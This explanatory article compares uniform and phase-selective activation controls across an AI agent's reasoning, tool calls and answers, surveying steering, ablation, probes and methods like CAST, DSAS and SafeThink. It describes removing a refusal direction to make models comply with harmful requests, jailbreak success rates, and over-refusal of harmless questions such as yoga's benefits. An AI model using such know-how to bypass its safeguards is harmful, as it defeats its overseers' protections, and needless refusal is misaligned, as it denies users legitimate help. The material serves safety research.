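# Whether to intervene differently in an AI agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answers

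## The phases of an agent's turn and how activations are changed

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over several steps and can use software tools, such as a file search, a web browser or an email program. The agent's turn is the text it writes in response to a user's request, and it has three phases: reasoning, which users often do not see; tool calls, which name a tool and its inputs; and a final answer.

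Many safety controls for language models work on text, such as filters that scan the request or the reply. Others work on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text. Developers can read those numbers for signs of a harmful plan, or change them to make a refusal more likely. A developer who puts such a control on an agent has to decide whether it should act the same way throughout the turn or change from one phase to the next. Most of the evidence on that choice dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from open-weight models, because outside researchers cannot alter the activations of a commercial model. Often they cannot read its reasoning either. Anthropic, for example, gives developers at most a summary of what its Claude models write while thinking.

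### One turn, step by step

Suppose someone at an accounting firm asks an agent to email the Harlow file to the client. The agent has one tool that searches files and another that sends email. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models make a convenient example, because their message format is public. As OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains, special tokens (reserved symbols in the model's vocabulary) mark where each message begins and ends, and each message the model writes belongs to a "channel": analysis for reasoning, commentary for tool calls, final for answers to the user. An appendix to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* prints the markers for a question about the weather. vllm-mlx's *harmony render* and vllm-mlx's *harmony tool parser*, documentation pages for software that handles this format, supply the markers for the tool result and the final answer.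 Applied to the Harlow request, the format looks like this:

| Stage | Content in the example | How gpt-oss marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | General instructions, descriptions of the two tools, the user's request | A start marker and the author's role open each message; an end marker closes it |
| Reasoning | A note that the file has to be found first | A channel marker and the word "analysis" open it; an end marker closes it |
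| Tool call | The search tool's name and the search term, as structured data | A channel marker, the word "commentary" and the tool's name open it; a call marker closes it |
| Tool result | The file's location | A start marker, with the tool as author and the assistant as recipient |
| Final answer | A sentence telling the user that the email has gone out | A channel marker and the word "final" open it; a return marker closes it |

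The model writes only the reasoning, the call and the answer. An outside program, the harness, supplies the tool result. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, built a harness for the smaller gpt-oss model that turns the conversation into tokens, queries the model and parses the response. If the response is a tool call, the harness reads the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool in an isolated container, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. A message on the final channel ends the task. The Harlow request takes at least two rounds, one to find the file and one to send it. Coding tasks can easily exceed 100 steps.

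Other developers mark the same boundaries differently. The models in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) put their reasoning between a pair of "think" tags, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes separate pairs of markers for tool calls and tool results. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, its current programming interface has a field called "phase" that labels an assistant message as commentary or final answer, and dropping the label from later requests can degrade the performance of recent models.

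The order of phases varies too. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* treats a whole loop of tool use as one turn. In the simpler pattern, Claude reasons only once, at the start of the turn. With "interleaved thinking", it can reason again after every tool result. On models that let developers force a tool call, the forced response begins with the call and contains no reasoning, so a control that acted only on reasoning would have no effect.

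Software can also misjudge where a phase ends. *Laguna* describes fixing a parser that searched the entire prompt for a closing tag to decide whether the current reasoning was over, so a tag left over from an earlier turn could make it give the wrong answer. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) traces a similar fault in gpt-oss to the model, which sometimes put a marker in the wrong place at a high sampling temperature (a setting that makes output more random). A single misplaced token led the software to look for a tool that did not exist. The harness can retry after such an error in ordinary use, but if a control switches on and off by phase, the same error can leave it off when it should act.

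### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. The smaller gpt-oss model has 24 layers and the larger has 36. At every layer each token has a vector of numbers, 2,880 of them in both models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out what a layer does to the vector x(t) of the token at position t, leaving aside some details:

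x̃(t) = x(t) + Attention(x(1), …, x(t))

x_next(t) = x̃(t) + MLP(x̃(t))

The attention step draws on the current token and all the tokens before it, while the MLP, a small neural network, works on the current token alone. Each adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into probabilities for the next token and picks one, and the computation repeats at the next position.

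Researchers often treat a concept such as harmfulness as a direction in the space of these vectors, and the usual way to find one is to subtract averages. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group and took the difference:

v = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts

Here h is the activation at one layer and one token position. They computed a candidate v for every layer and each template token between the instruction and the reply, tested the candidates on a separate set of prompts, and kept the one that worked best. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formula to a slightly different contrast, between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it did not. The two contrasts may give different directions, because models refuse some harmless requests and accept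 some harmful ones.

In a reasoning model, researchers also have to choose which tokens to average. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, take one direction from the end of the user's instruction and another from the end of the reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, average over the end of the prompt in one version and over all the reasoning tokens in another. A researcher can therefore measure a direction in one phase and apply it in another, and if the control fails, either choice may be the cause.

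### Steering, ablation, patching and probes

Steering adds the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + a·v

The number a is the dose. A negative dose pushes the other way, for example from refusal toward compliance. Ablation takes out whatever part of the activation already lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (v̂·h)v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length one and v̂·h measures how far h extends along it. Take a toy activation with only two numbers, (3, 4), and let v̂ be (1, 0). Steering along v̂ with a dose of 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever it held before. Ablation leaves an activation alone if it has no component along the direction. Arditi and colleagues also show how to build ablation permanently into a model, by removing the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. That edit has the same effect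 as ablation at every token, which means that it cannot tell one phase from another.

Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another:

h_destination(t) ← h_source(t)

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher picks two similar prompts that lead to different behavior, then runs the first, or source, prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the second, or target, prompt, overwriting selected activations with the saved ones, and checks how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which the source prompt about the Eiffel Tower leads to "Paris" and the target prompt about the Colosseum leads to "Rome". If a patch at one layer and position changes "Rome" to "Paris", the patched activation was enough to produce the change. An agent researcher could do the same with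 two versions of the Harlow request, one naming the client and one naming a stranger, and patch the end of the reasoning to see whether the recipient in the tool call changes.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching an activation from a run that shows a behavior into one that does not tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behavior, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is *necessary*. The two tests can disagree, for example when either of two components can produce a refusal without the other. Disrupting only one leaves the refusal in place, so a researcher who ran only the second test on each component would wrongly dismiss both. Patching results also hold only for the kinds of prompt used in the experiment.

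A probe reads the activations without changing them. It is a small classifier, often a weighted sum turned into a score between 0 and 1, trained on activations whose labels the researcher knows. If the score for "harmful" passes a threshold while the model writes the email call, the harness can hold the call for review. But an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Researchers need steering, ablation or patching to test whether the model uses it.

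### Uniform and phase-selective control

One formula covers both ways of applying a steering vector to a whole turn. With t as the position of a token in the conversation,

h′(t) = h(t) + m(t)·a·v

The mask, m(t), is 1 at the tokens where the control acts and 0 at the others. Uniform control sets m(t) to 1 everywhere. Arditi and colleagues did this, adding their vector at a single layer and at all token positions. Phase-selective control makes m(t) depend on the phase, for example by setting it to 1 in tool calls and 0 in reasoning and answers. The dose and direction can also vary by phase. For ablation, the mask multiplies the part the formula subtracts, and for a probe it selects the tokens to score.

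Intervening "everywhere" means also intervening on the prompt and the tool results, which the model reads but did not write, so intervening on only the generated tokens is already somewhat selective. The phases also differ greatly in length. The smaller gpt-oss model averages more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a call that sends an email may need a few dozen. In such an agent, a uniform intervention therefore acts mostly on reasoning tokens.

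The activation at each token determines the *next* token, and a gpt-oss model writes a tool's name before its arguments. A mask that turns on only after the harness recognizes a tool call can therefore still change the address on an email, but not the choice of the email tool. To affect that choice, the intervention must already be active at the end of the reasoning, before the harness can detect the call.

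### Two routes from an early change to later tokens

Switching a control off at a phase boundary does not undo its earlier effects. One reason is that the software caches results computed for all the earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the model's attention layers use these results when it writes a tool call. If the control changed a reasoning token's activations at layer 10, the layers above it cached altered values for that token. The tool call then draws on those values even though m(t) is 0 by the time the model writes it.

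The other route is the text itself. Under steering, the model might write that the Harlow file is confidential and that it should check the address first. That sentence stays in the conversation as ordinary input, with the same words it would have if a person had typed it.

A researcher can separate the routes by keeping the text, discarding the cache and having the model process everything again with steering off. Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The model complied with 94% of them when it was steered toward compliance and wrote new reasoning. It complied with 48% when it was given that steered reasoning with steering off, so the text alone carried about half of the effect. The other half cannot be credited to stored activations alone, because in the 94%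 run the steering also acted directly on the tokens of the answer. The experiments did not include a run that steered only the reasoning and kept the cache, which would be needed to isolate the effect of stored activations.

An agent's written reasoning can influence its later steps for as long as the harness keeps it in context. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the reasoning through a series of tool calls and discards it when the user sends a new message, while the calls and their results remain. OpenAI likewise tells developers to remove reasoning from past turns for gpt-oss, whereas the Laguna models were trained with all earlier reasoning in context. In harmless tasks, later tool calls seem to draw on the retained text. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping it improved reasoning models' results on a multi-turn tool-calling benchmark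 by roughly 2 to 5%.

### The 2024 account of refusal, and phase versus context

Much of this research builds on a result that Arditi and colleagues published in June 2024. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that controlled refusal. Ablating it made the models answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction from Qwen 7B's weights raised its rate of compliance with the harmful requests in a standard test from 7% to 79%. Later studies found that several directions are involved in refusal, and Yamaguchi and colleagues report that ablation works less reliably in reasoning models. The models in the 2024 study had no separate reasoning phase and no tools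 to call.

An agent differs from those chat models in its context as well as its phases. Its prompt describes tools, tool results from outside enter the conversation, and the request is often to do something rather than to explain it. Context alone can change how well an intervention works. In the same 2024 experiments, Llama-2 7B with the refusal direction removed complied with 23% of harmful requests with its standard system prompt and 80% without it. Both figures come from plain chat replies, so a difference between phases can't explain the gap.

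Much of the evidence about agents compares contexts in this way. Researchers might ask a model in chat how to leak the Harlow file, then give the same model an email tool and tell it to leak the file, and find that it refuses less often in the second case. That would be a reason to measure the refusal direction on agent tasks or use a larger dose there, both of which are compatible with a uniform control. It would not show that the reasoning and the tool call *within* one turn need different treatment. To test that, they would have to hold the context fixed and vary the phase, for instance by applying the same vector at the same dose first only to the reasoning and then only to the call.

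## The case for one rule in every phase

The markers between an agent's phases tell software where to send the text, with calls going to a tool and answers to the user. They don't necessarily correspond to where danger arises. A company that wants to stop its agent from emailing the Harlow file to a stranger cares about preventing the email, and the first sign of trouble might appear in any phase. Developers who think interventions shouldn't be divided by phase can choose among three versions of a single rule. They can add the same vector at every token, keep the vector but reset its strength for each context, or let the model's activations determine when the vector acts and how strongly.

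### The same vector at every token

A uniform control has few ways to fail. It needs no parser, so a misplaced marker or a leftover closing tag cannot switch it off. It acts at the end of the reasoning, where it can still affect which tool the model picks, and it works when a developer forces a tool call and the model skips its reasoning. If the developer implements it by removing a direction from the model's weights, there is no extra code to run.

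A phase mask gives up these advantages, so it should work better to justify its use. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Sparks of Rationality*, though they studied economic choice, not safety. They extracted vectors for emotions such as fear and anger and added them at two layers of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, while it answered questions such as whether to take a sure sum or gamble for a larger one. In their main experiments they steered every generated token, and in an appendix they steered only the reasoning. Both versions used a dose of 40, the top of the range that had worked best for this model.

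They then compared four fitted curves: how often the model gambled as the gamble became more favorable, how much it valued larger gains, how it weighted probabilities, and how large a gain it required before it would risk a loss. Restricting the vector to the reasoning changed some details of the curves but did not reliably shrink the overall shift in behavior. Tak and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the vector's influence acts through the reasoning. Their sample transcripts make this plausible. When a larger model in the same family chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow under a strong fear vector, it wrote "I'm shaking" in the middle of its reasoning, and those words then became part of the input to its answer.

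For these tasks, then, steering the answer adds little once the vector has steered the reasoning. A supporter of uniform control can take this as a sign that the mask is useless, but a supporter of intervening only in the reasoning can cite the same result, since steering the reasoning alone was enough. The answers were also very short, often just the text of the chosen option, so the two versions differed at only a handful of tokens. Separating the two readings would have required a third version that steered only the answer. The phases would look interchangeable if that version had moved the choices as much as the other two, and the reasoning would look like the place to intervene if it had had no effect. The comparison also covered only one model at one high dose, with no refusals or tool calls, and a lower dose might have revealed a difference.

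### The same vector at a different dose

A dose that works in chat may be too weak or too strong in an agent. The simplest remedy is to keep the vector and change the dose. To find the new dose, a developer can run the model at several doses in each context and plot how often it refuses. The curve usually starts flat, climbs and levels off. The half-effect dose, or EC50 (a term from pharmacology), is the dose at which the refusal rate is halfway between its starting and final levels.

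In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured such curves for six open-weight models, first in plain chat and then in an agent setup where the model reasons, calls dummy tools and reads their results. Some runs steered the model toward refusal and others away from it. Pinto had earlier summarized each model with a single ratio, the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat, and called some models amplifiers and others attenuators. In the revised study, Pinto rejects that classification because the ratio depends on the dose.

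An invented example shows why. Suppose a vector can raise a model's refusal rate to nearly 100% in both contexts. In chat the model starts at 0% and the half-effect dose is 10. In the agent it starts at 10% and the half-effect dose is 5. If both curves have a common S-like shape, the increase in refusals at dose a, in percentage points, is

increase(a) = (100 − start) × a² / (a² + EC50²)

| Dose | Increase in chat | Increase in agent | Agent ÷ chat |
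|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 45 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 50 | 72 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 80 | 85 | 1.06 |
| 40 | 94 | 89 | 0.94 |

The developer needs to know that the agent reaches half of its maximum effect at half the dose required in chat. A test at a single dose would miss this, because steering appears more than twice as effective in the agent as in chat at a dose of 5, but slightly less effective at a dose of 40. The ratio between the two effects approaches 1 as the dose increases because both curves level off. It falls below 1 because the agent already refused 10% of requests without steering, so its refusal rate had less room to rise.

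In all five cases that Pinto could score this way, the ratio crossed 1 as the dose changed. It fell from 3.88 to 0.59 when the vector suppressed refusal in OLMo-2-7B, and rose from 0.07 to 1.11 when the vector induced refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. A ratio measured at a single dose can also hide shifts in opposite directions. At one dose each, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B had nearly the same ratio, 1.00 and 1.04, although moving to the agent raised the half-effect dose in Llama and lowered it in Qwen.

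The half-effect doses themselves give a more useful comparison. Each model has its own dose scale, so the last column, which divides the agent's figure by the chat figure, is the one to compare across rows:

| Model and aim of the steering | Half-effect dose in chat | Half-effect dose in agent | Agent dose as a share of chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
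| Qwen2.5-3B, induce refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B, suppress refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppress refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

A developer who copied the chat setting to the agent would give Qwen2.5-7B nearly three times the dose needed to suppress refusal, and would give Llama slightly too little to induce it. The small difference for Qwen2.5-3B could be due to chance.

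It is unclear why the dose shifts. Three possible explanations all predict the wrong direction for Llama, where the half-effect dose rose in the agent. The simplest is based on the overall size of the activations, which were 9 to 14% smaller in the agent in all five cases Pinto measured. A vector of fixed length is a relatively larger push on smaller activations, so the half-effect dose should fall everywhere. The other two explanations are based on where the activations start along the vector and on how much of the push reaches later layers. Before running Gemma, Pinto registered a forecast that its half-effect dose would rise, but it fell by 38%. For now, a developer has to measure the curve in the agent.

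The percentages in the table are rough because they depend on the mathematical form of the fitted curve, and Pinto defends only the direction of each shift. The one increase, in Llama, is no longer clearly different from zero under a stricter rule about which doses to include. Pinto also left out two other cases, one because the model's output became incoherent at high doses and distorted the fit.

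None of this evidence separates the phases of a turn. Pinto kept the vector and dose constant throughout each run, so the study supports resetting the dose once per context. It does not show whether the reasoning and the tool call within an agent's turn have different half-effect doses, but the same method could measure this.

Changing the dose also doesn't help if the vector points the wrong way in the new context. Pinto checked this on one model by extracting a second vector from prompts in the agent's format, and the half-effect dose still shifted in the same direction. This result is reassuring but narrow. Other researchers have measured the angle between chat and tool directions more directly.

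### Letting the activations set the dose

Steering at every token has a cost even at the right dose, because most requests are harmless. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, give an example in which a small Qwen model with a refusal vector declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, known as CAST, adds a second vector, c, that serves only to detect harmful requests. It replaces the mask from the steering formula with a test on the activation h:

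m = 1 if similarity(h, part of h along c) > θ, and 0 otherwise

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and θ is a threshold. At some layers the inequality is reversed. A search over the training prompts finds the layer, threshold and direction of the inequality that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues built c by generating 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, pairing each with a harmless one, and taking the main direction along which the activations of the two groups varied.

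On new prompts, the method raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 46% to 91% in Qwen 1.5 Chat, while the rate for harmless requests rose from 0% to 2%. In Hermes 2 Pro, the rate rose from 19% to 83% for harmful requests and from 1% to 2.4% for harmless ones. Developers can also combine several detectors, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. These detectors divide requests by subject, and safety policies are more about subject than phase.

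CAST is less well suited to an agent's later steps. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST for comparison, explains that the standard implementation runs its test only while the model processes the prompt. If the test succeeds, the vector acts on every later token, whatever its phase. The Harlow request would seem harmless, so the vector would not be applied. If the model then planned in its reasoning to send the file to a stranger, the test would already be over. The test could run again when the harness returns a tool result and the model processes new input, but by then the model has already written its first call.

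Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, remove this limitation by testing every token at every steered layer. Their method, DSAS, uses a probe with an output g(h) between 0 and 1. For a simple steering vector it amounts to

h′ = h + g(h)·a·v

In the earlier toy example, the activation was (3, 4), the vector (1, 0) and the dose 2. If the probe's output is 0.9, the result is (4.8, 4). If it is 0.05, the result is (3.1, 4), and the model's behavior barely changes. The dose therefore varies within a sentence, and it can do so in reasoning, tool calls and final answers without any marker to tell them apart.

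Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train each layer's probe on two sets of text, one with the unwanted behavior and one that steering should leave alone. They first average the activations over each text, because it is often unclear which words make a passage toxic. Developers can skip any layer whose probe is inaccurate. The extra computation is tiny compared with that of the layer itself.

Both methods still push on every number in the activation once they switch on. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two tests for each individual number, or dimension. The first keeps a dimension only if its values reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic text. The second looks at the current value and steers the dimension only if that value is more typical of toxic text. With ⊙ for multiplication dimension by dimension, the update becomes

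h′ = h + a·g(h)·(m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

where m_sep and m_post contain a 1 for each dimension that passes the first and second test. If the first number in (3, 4) looks toxic and the second does not, the vector changes only the first.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods at settings that kept losses in fluency and knowledge within a fixed limit. Gemma-3 4B wrote toxic continuations 6.52% of the time without steering, 3.70% with CAST, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with DSAS plus the new tests. Most of the gain came from the test on current values. On the smaller Qwen-3 1.7B, the toxicity rate was higher with DSAS (4.06%) than with CAST (3.56%), although Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues had found DSAS better in their own experiments.

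These results suggest that a model needs less steering than uniform control gives it. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested how much less by steering randomly chosen tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens preserved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Emotions were harder to induce, and steering 70% of the tokens preserved a little over 75% of the effect. The best steering strength per token rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so developers can partly make up for steering fewer tokens by steering each one more strongly.

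When a random half of the tokens is steered, the steered tokens are scattered through the whole text, so every unsteered token has steered ones shortly before it. Leaving out one phase creates a single long gap instead, and in a short tool call that gap covers everything that matters. The coin-flip result is therefore weak evidence that steering only the reasoning or only the answer would work.

### A fixed budget of steered tokens

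*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the coin-flip study by the same group, tests which tokens are worth steering. Every method had the same vector, dose and budget (the share of tokens it could steer), and only the choice of tokens differed. One competing method chose tokens at random, and others steered where the model was most uncertain about the next token.

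They proposed two methods of their own. CFP measures how far the activation already points in the desired direction and steers the tokens where it points that way least. CLABS adds a memory of recent tokens. It first computes the shortfall e, the gap between a target level of alignment and the level at the current token. It also keeps a running average of past shortfalls, and sets the probability of steering from both:

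average = 0.8 × previous average + 0.2 × e

probability = p₀ + 1.0 × e + 0.2 × average

The probability of steering cannot go below 0 or above 1, and p₀ is a constant that keeps total steering within the budget. Suppose p₀ is 0.1 and the current shortfall is 0.5. If the text was on target until now, the average shortfall is 0.1 and the probability is 0.62. If the shortfall has been 0.5 for a long stretch, the average is 0.5 and the probability is 0.70. At these settings, the probability depends mostly on the current token and only modestly on earlier ones.

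The group tested the methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the tasks of reducing toxicity, inducing fear and inducing sadness. Both new methods changed behavior more than the other budgeted methods in all six combinations of model and task. At the smallest budgets, they had two to three times the effect of choosing tokens at random or by uncertainty. On the emotion tasks, CLABS achieved 89 to 92% of the effect of full steering while steering about half of the tokens. Each method steered a share of tokens within four percentage points of its budget, so exceeding the budget does not explain the result.

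The difference in quality was also large. Eshraghi and colleagues applied the toxicity vector to Gemma while it answered 200 ordinary instructions, and two other language models judged each answer against the unsteered one. In the table, lower perplexity means more fluent text, and a win rate above 50% means the judge preferred the steered answer:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
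|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.91 | – | – |
| All | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 0.89 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56.2% | 55.6% |

This is the best evidence for the third version of the single rule, and it counts against the first. Steering every token made the text much worse, while a rule that followed the activations kept most of the effect and did little damage to the text. Such a rule can also act more in some phases than in others, even if it makes no reference to phases. It will act mainly in the reasoning if signs of a harmful plan appear mainly there, and it can act on the tool call if they first appear in the recipient's address. The developer doesn't have to guess the right phase in advance.

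However, none of these experiments included a method that chose tokens by phase, so they cannot show that choosing by activations works better. The fixed budget would suit that comparison well. One method could use its budget on reasoning tokens, another on tool-call tokens, and a third on tokens chosen by their activations.

The tests also used short passages of text, where an occasional miss does little harm because a toxicity score averages over the passage. An email goes to one address, which may be only a few tokens long, and a method that steers half of all tokens could skip those tokens. The limit on steering is meant to make the comparison fair, so a developer protecting an email tool could drop it and steer whenever the activations look wrong.

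### When the setting changes

All three versions take measurements from one setting and apply them in another. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* shows how poorly such measurements can transfer. Liu and Sreedhar gave models questions that invite familiar errors of judgment, such as ignoring how common something is, and counted how often each model made the error. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, moving the steering dose from +5 to −5 raised the error rate steadily from 31% to 69%, and the output stayed coherent throughout.

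They then ran the same procedure on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with the same architecture that had learned to write out its reasoning. They tried four layers, including the one where a probe worked best. The error rate changed little and showed no steady trend, with a total range of 5 percentage points at one late layer. A probe could still detect the same bias in the activations.

This is a serious problem for control by internal state. A probe could detect the bias at the right tokens and switch on a vector that has no effect. DSAS and CLABS improve the timing of an intervention, but they use whatever vector they are given. A developer who moved a well-tested refusal vector from a chat model to a reasoning agent might see the probe fire as expected and wrongly conclude that the control worked.

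The failure may have a simple remedy. Liu and Sreedhar used a fixed scale of doses, but Pinto's half-effect doses ran from about 5 in Llama to over 2,000 in Gemma, so R1-Distill may have needed a stronger dose. Liu and Sreedhar leave open whether a calibrated or changing dose, or steering at several layers, would have worked, and their main comparison covers only two models. The failure is a reason to refit the vector for a reasoning model, which a developer can do while keeping one rule for the whole turn.

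Two of Liu and Sreedhar's side results bear more directly on phases. In Qwen-3-8B, which can run with reasoning on or off, the directions they measured in either mode did not transfer to the other. Biased cases were also easier to separate from unbiased ones in some parts of the reasoning than in others. Liu and Sreedhar do not claim that this reveals distinct stages of thought, but it does suggest that the same probe score could mean different things at different points in a turn. If it does, a single threshold would be too strict in some places and too lax in others.

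DSAS's probe training could make this worse in an agent. Reasoning tokens can far outnumber tool-call tokens, so an average over the whole turn would reflect almost only the reasoning. A developer could instead train the probe on equal numbers of examples from reasoning, calls and answers, then measure its errors in each phase. If one threshold works about equally well in all three, phase labels add nothing. If the threshold that catches harmful calls also flags much harmless reasoning, the developer has a reason to set thresholds by phase, or even to train separate adapters (small sets of added weights) for different phases.

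## The case for acting on the reasoning

A developer who treats the phases differently could start with the reasoning, because it comes first. Suppose the agent finds the Harlow file and then writes in its reasoning that an address in the search result must be the client's, when it belongs to a stranger. If a control corrects this sentence, the model reads the corrected version when it picks a tool, fills in the address and reports back to the user. A control on the tool call could stop the email, but the mistaken plan would stay in the conversation and the agent might try again another way. A control on the reasoning also acts before anything has happened outside the model.

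This argument assumes that a small early correction is enough, and that its effect lasts into the call and the answer.

### SafeThink: a short phrase when the reasoning turns unsafe

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called SafeThink on six open-weight models that reason about images as well as text. Training a model to reason can weaken its safety. In the Hades test, 69% of attacks succeeded against R1-Onevision, one of the six, compared with 19% against the model it was built from.

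SafeThink edits the text of the reasoning and leaves the activations alone. It works one step at a time:

1. The model proposes the next step of its reasoning.
2. A separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3, scores the reasoning so far, including the new step, on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is 0 or higher, the step stays and the model continues.
4. If the score is below 0, the software discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and samples three new versions to find a safe one.

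Ghosal and colleagues found the phrase by having GPT-4 suggest corrections to unsafe reasoning, each one to five tokens long. They kept the correction that most often led to a safe next step while changing the model's predictions little. "Wait, think again" rarely helped, so the explicit mention of safety seems to matter more than the pause.

They used four sets of attacks, some in text and some hidden in images. An attack counted as successful if any of three sampled responses contained harmful content, whether in the reasoning or the answer. The table gives one or two results from each set:

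| Attacks and model | Success rate without SafeThink | Success rate with SafeThink |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakV-28K, LlamaV-o1 | 63.3% | 5.7% |
| JailbreakV-28K, VLAA-Thinker | 20.4% | 4.4% |
| Hades, R1-Onevision | 69.1% | 5.7% |
| FigStep, OpenVLThinker | 49.2% | 4.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench, Vision-R1 | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-CoT | 58.1% | 7.9% |

SafeThink left average accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, unchanged at 63.5% and added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to response times. When Ghosal and colleagues made the threshold stricter, raising it from 0 to 0.3, LlamaV-o1's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 60.5% because the software interrupted harmless reasoning too.

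The experiments also limited SafeThink to the first few steps. Most of the drop in successful attacks came within three steps, and often within two. This shows that early correction is enough, but the experiments never delayed the first correction until, say, the fifth step, so they don't show whether late correction would fail. Acting early does not guarantee a large drop, however. Another defense, which opens the reasoning with a fixed sentence about thinking of safety first, reduced the average attack success rate only from 44% to 32%, while SafeThink, which responds to unsafe steps, reduced it to 5%.

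In all these tests the attack was in the request, so the danger was present from the start. An agent might instead encounter a malicious instruction in a tool result after twenty calls, so the control would have to check the first few steps after every result. SafeThink also depends on its safety model detecting the problem, and reasoning that confuses two clients' addresses may contain nothing that looks harmful.

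### PAIR: a direction for each stage of the reasoning

In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) divide the reasoning into stages and steer each stage with its own direction. Their method, PAIR, is meant to improve the correctness of answers, not safety.

They sampled 32 solutions to each question and split them into steps at markers such as "Step 2" or "Next". Solutions vary in length, so PAIR assigns steps to stages by relative position. With five stages, a three-step solution fills stages 1, 3 and 5. PAIR then compares solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, always for the same question and the same stage b, and fits a direction w_b that separates them. During generation it applies

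h′ = h + λ·w_b

λ = min(λ_max, α·max(0, r_b − s_b(h)))

Here s_b(h) scores the current activation, and r_b is a reference score that three quarters of the successful training examples exceeded. He and colleagues set both α and λ_max to 5 for the mathematics tests. If the reference is 0.8 and the current score is 0.5, the dose λ is 1.5. A score of −1 would give a dose of 9, which λ_max caps at 5. The dose is 0 when the activation scores above the reference.

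On a set of logic puzzles, an ordinary probe for correctness averaged 0.72 when it ranked solutions to different questions, but only 0.52 (chance is 0.5) when it ranked solutions to the same question. The probe had apparently learned to recognize hard questions. A probe for harmful plans could fail in the same way if it learned which requests sound dangerous but couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one for the same email.

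He and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at one stage at a time and then at every stage in turn:

| Steering | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 42.0% | 74.6% |
| Stage 1 only | 83.3% | 47.3% | 76.0% |
| Stage 2 only | 82.6% | 44.7% | 70.6% |
| Stage 3 only | 80.0% | 42.0% | 69.3% |
| Stage 4 only | 79.3% | 42.7% | 76.0% |
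| Stage 5 only | 79.3% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Every stage, each with its own direction | 84.6% | 47.3% | 76.0% |

On both mathematics tests, the model responded most to steering at stage 1 and not at all at stage 5, but on the logic puzzles, steering at stage 4 did as well as steering at stage 1. The full method beat steering at stage 1 alone only on GSM8K, by 1.3 points. The results therefore support acting early more than they support giving each stage its own direction.

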